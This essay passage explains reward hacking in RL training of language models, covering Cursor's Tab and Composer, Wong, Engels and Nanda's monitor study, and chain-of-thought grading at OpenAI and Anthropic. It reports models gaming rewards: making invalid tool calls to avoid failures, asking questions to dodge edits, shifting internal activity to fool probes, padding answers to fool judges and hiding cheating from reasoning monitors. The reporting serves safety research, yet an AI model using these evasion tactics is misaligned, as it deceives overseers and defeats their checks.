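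After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and usage stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49. The model evidently lowered its penalties by making fewer suggestions that users could reject. Cursor partly intended this, because unwanted suggestions distract programmers.

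Jain does not compare this method with imitating what users typed after rejecting a suggestion, so the results don't show which use of the same corrections works better.

### Asking instead of editing

Silence is a worse outcome for Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, because users have asked it to do the work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model on users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from conversations with the current version and turns the reactions into rewards. It then updates, tests and releases the model. The whole cycle takes about five hours. During this training, Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards.

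Cursor's model Composer uses tool calls to read files and run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from receiving a negative reward.

If a model scores 1 for success and −1 for failure, and succeeds at one in five tasks of a certain kind, a genuine attempt at such a task scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Discarded examples can become more common even though the model never trains on them, because lowering the probability of penalized answers leaves more probability for all the others. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

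The other way was to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and a question contains no code for the user to reject, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. They write that editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

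Both habits lowered the penalty without improving the code, but neither was an attempt to hide from a person. Asking a question gives the user more say in what happens next, and a broken tool call was missing only from the training program's records. Cursor could fix both quickly because it was watching for changes such as a falling rate of edits.

The usual measures of success might not have revealed them. In a live comparison, real-time training raised the persistence of Composer's edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But a model could also improve both figures by attempting only the easier edits, so it was important that Cursor also tracked how often the model edited at all.

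Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that each attempt becomes a bug report. This holds for faults that users notice, but code with a hidden fault gets the same reward as sound code if the user accepts it. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge a complete result. That may make the feedback clearer, but the user will have seen less of how the agent produced the result.

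### Penalizing a monitor's alarm

An automatic monitor can check far more answers than any user. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied what happens when training penalizes the answers a monitor flags. They built three training environments with flaws that allow *reward hacking*, earning reward without doing the task as intended. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in each environment and repeated every condition ten times.

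Most of the experiments used 992 programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests, but the model could replace the function that ran the tests with its own. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. In every run without a monitor, the model learned to hack.

Wong and colleagues then added one of two monitors, either a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, or a *judge*, which is a much larger language model that scores the finished answer for signs of hacking. An alarm took away 3 points, the same number that passing the tests added. The model still learned to hack in most runs.

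One reason is that, even with the penalty, hacking still earned more reward on average than an honest attempt. The table combines the rewards with each monitor's accuracy, measured on a separate set of answers from before the monitored training. It assumes an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time, roughly the rate when hacking began. The last two rows are artificial monitors that Wong and colleagues made by flipping correct labels at random.

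| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

Hacking brought a higher average reward than not hacking from the start when the probe was used. The two averages were almost equal with the judge, so even slightly more convincing hacks would make hacking the better-rewarded option. If the judge's detection rate fell to 40%, the average reward for hacking would be 2.30.

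The monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the probe and the judge, although by the arithmetic it should have failed badly. Wong and colleagues conclude that the pattern of a monitor's errors may matter more than their number, because the model can't learn anything from random errors. Random inspections of the robot's two routes would have worked for a similar reason.

### How the model got past the monitors

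In the runs with a probe, the model first hacked in ways that the probe had never detected. After hacking became common, the model's internal activity also shifted, so the probe gave lower scores to the same text. During training, the model received information about the probe only through the reward.

In the runs with a judge, the hacked answers included more explanation and more reassuring signs of testing. For example, 29% had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% of the hacked answers in unmonitored runs. Each of these features correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains the evasion. Three other judges not used in training also became less accurate on these answers, with drops of 30 to 34%, compared with 43% for the judge used in training. A second judge would therefore have given less protection than you would expect from its independent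 design.

Hacking also occurred in every unmonitored run, so the penalty did not cause it. But the extra explanations became common only in runs with the judge, and the probe's scores fell most where the penalty made up a larger part of the reward. This is good evidence, which the Road Runner experiment lacked, that the penalty caused at least some of the evasion.

In one run, the model learned to avoid being flagged by the probe without ever having hacked. Wong and colleagues had made the probe very sensitive, and at first it wrongly flagged about 60% of the answers. By the end of training, it flagged almost none, and the model's internal activity had shifted away from what the probe detects. Having fewer flags improved the model's score, although there was no hacking to correct. A probe that has lost its sensitivity in this way might also miss real hacking later.

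Unlike a human supervisor, these monitors examine every answer and never take over. A person could hardly check every answer, since one run of 400 training steps produces 102,400 of them. The model can still fool the monitors, as the Atari agent fooled the Blocker, but it can't hide answers from them. When a monitor raises an alarm, it doesn't supply a better answer, so the experiment has no correction data and can't be used to compare a penalty with imitation.

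The study used one small model and flaws that a program could verify exactly. Wong and colleagues note that a larger model might evade monitors in more sophisticated ways. But better monitors might also stay effective for longer.

### Changing what the alarm does

Wong and colleagues also tried *screening*, which removes a flagged answer from training without penalizing it. With the probe, screening completely prevented the shift in internal activity, but the model still hacked in ways the probe did not detect. With the judge, screening did not help.

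Dropping an answer from this training puts it at much less of a disadvantage than dropping a corrected episode before cloning, which acts as a penalty. Cloning makes every remaining answer more likely, whereas this training compares the remaining answers with their own average and makes only the better ones more likely.

This also explains why perfect screening can fail. When Wong and colleagues removed every true hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test and its solution was wrong. Some answers replaced the test but also solved the problem, so they stayed in the data and earned full reward. Models learned to replace the test from these answers, and nothing in the training penalized it.

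Small penalties failed because hacking remained worthwhile even when the monitor caught it. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when the probe was used, they also coincided with a larger shift in the model's internal activity. The most extreme version scaled the penalty with the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving answers that made no real attempt at the problem. These answers escaped the penalty largely because the model's internal activity had shifted even further than in the runs that hacked, so the probe gave them low scores. Like Composer's questions, they lowered the penalty without completing the task.

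Hacking was less common on easier problems, even with no change to the monitor. When the model could already solve about half of the problems, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack. Honest work then earned reward more often, so the model had less to gain from cheating.

Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in their other two environments, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or, for probes, screening. In one environment, a medical chat model received partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The changes reduced this agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, with little or no loss of accuracy.

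The other environment rewarded detail in biographies too heavily, so the model invented facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Penalties for alarms can evidently work, but fixing the reward worked better. A reference text supported 11% of the model's claims without a monitor, 32% with the improved judge, and 49% with a better-balanced reward.

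### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Wong and colleagues turned off the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Developers often monitor this text because it can reveal a plan that doesn't appear in the answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out.

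Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its chain of thought can remove the mention without stopping the cheating. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of the finding, penalties from a monitor that reads the chain of thought can fail to suppress reward hacking and lead to obfuscated reasoning.

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a test. Cheating always works, while honest attempts work 35% of the time. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and subtracts 1 when it detects cheating. It detects 90% of cheating when the model states its plan to cheat and 20% when it doesn't.

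| Behaviour | Monitor's alarm affects reward | Monitor's alarm does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and says so | 0.10 | 1 |
| Cheats without saying so | 0.80 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The penalty makes cheating silently the model's best option. Without it, the model still benefits from cheating but gains nothing by leaving out its plan. It therefore still cheats, but the developers are much more likely to find out and can then repair the test.

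OpenAI takes this approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its initial guidelines for the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models, published on 28 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. They also recommend that graders still penalize attempts to exploit a test environment, and that separate monitors alert a person to misaligned actions and automatically pause the run.

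This arrangement removes the most direct reward for misleading reasoning, but some pressure toward it remains. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned from penalties on answers could carry over to the reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite later work by Drori and colleagues, which suggests that monitors that read only outputs may also lead to obfuscated reasoning.

The rule is also easy to break by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had exposed the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of recent models to some graders during training. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor and kept its policy of avoiding such grading. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly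 agreed with the analysis.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same mistake at another developer, where about 8% of the chains of thought were exposed to the reward function. Redwood is more worried that such mistakes could hide misbehaviour. Training tends to make problems less visible, so a model might misbehave in ways its developers no longer notice, or misbehave deliberately while its reasoning makes the misbehaviour look accidental.
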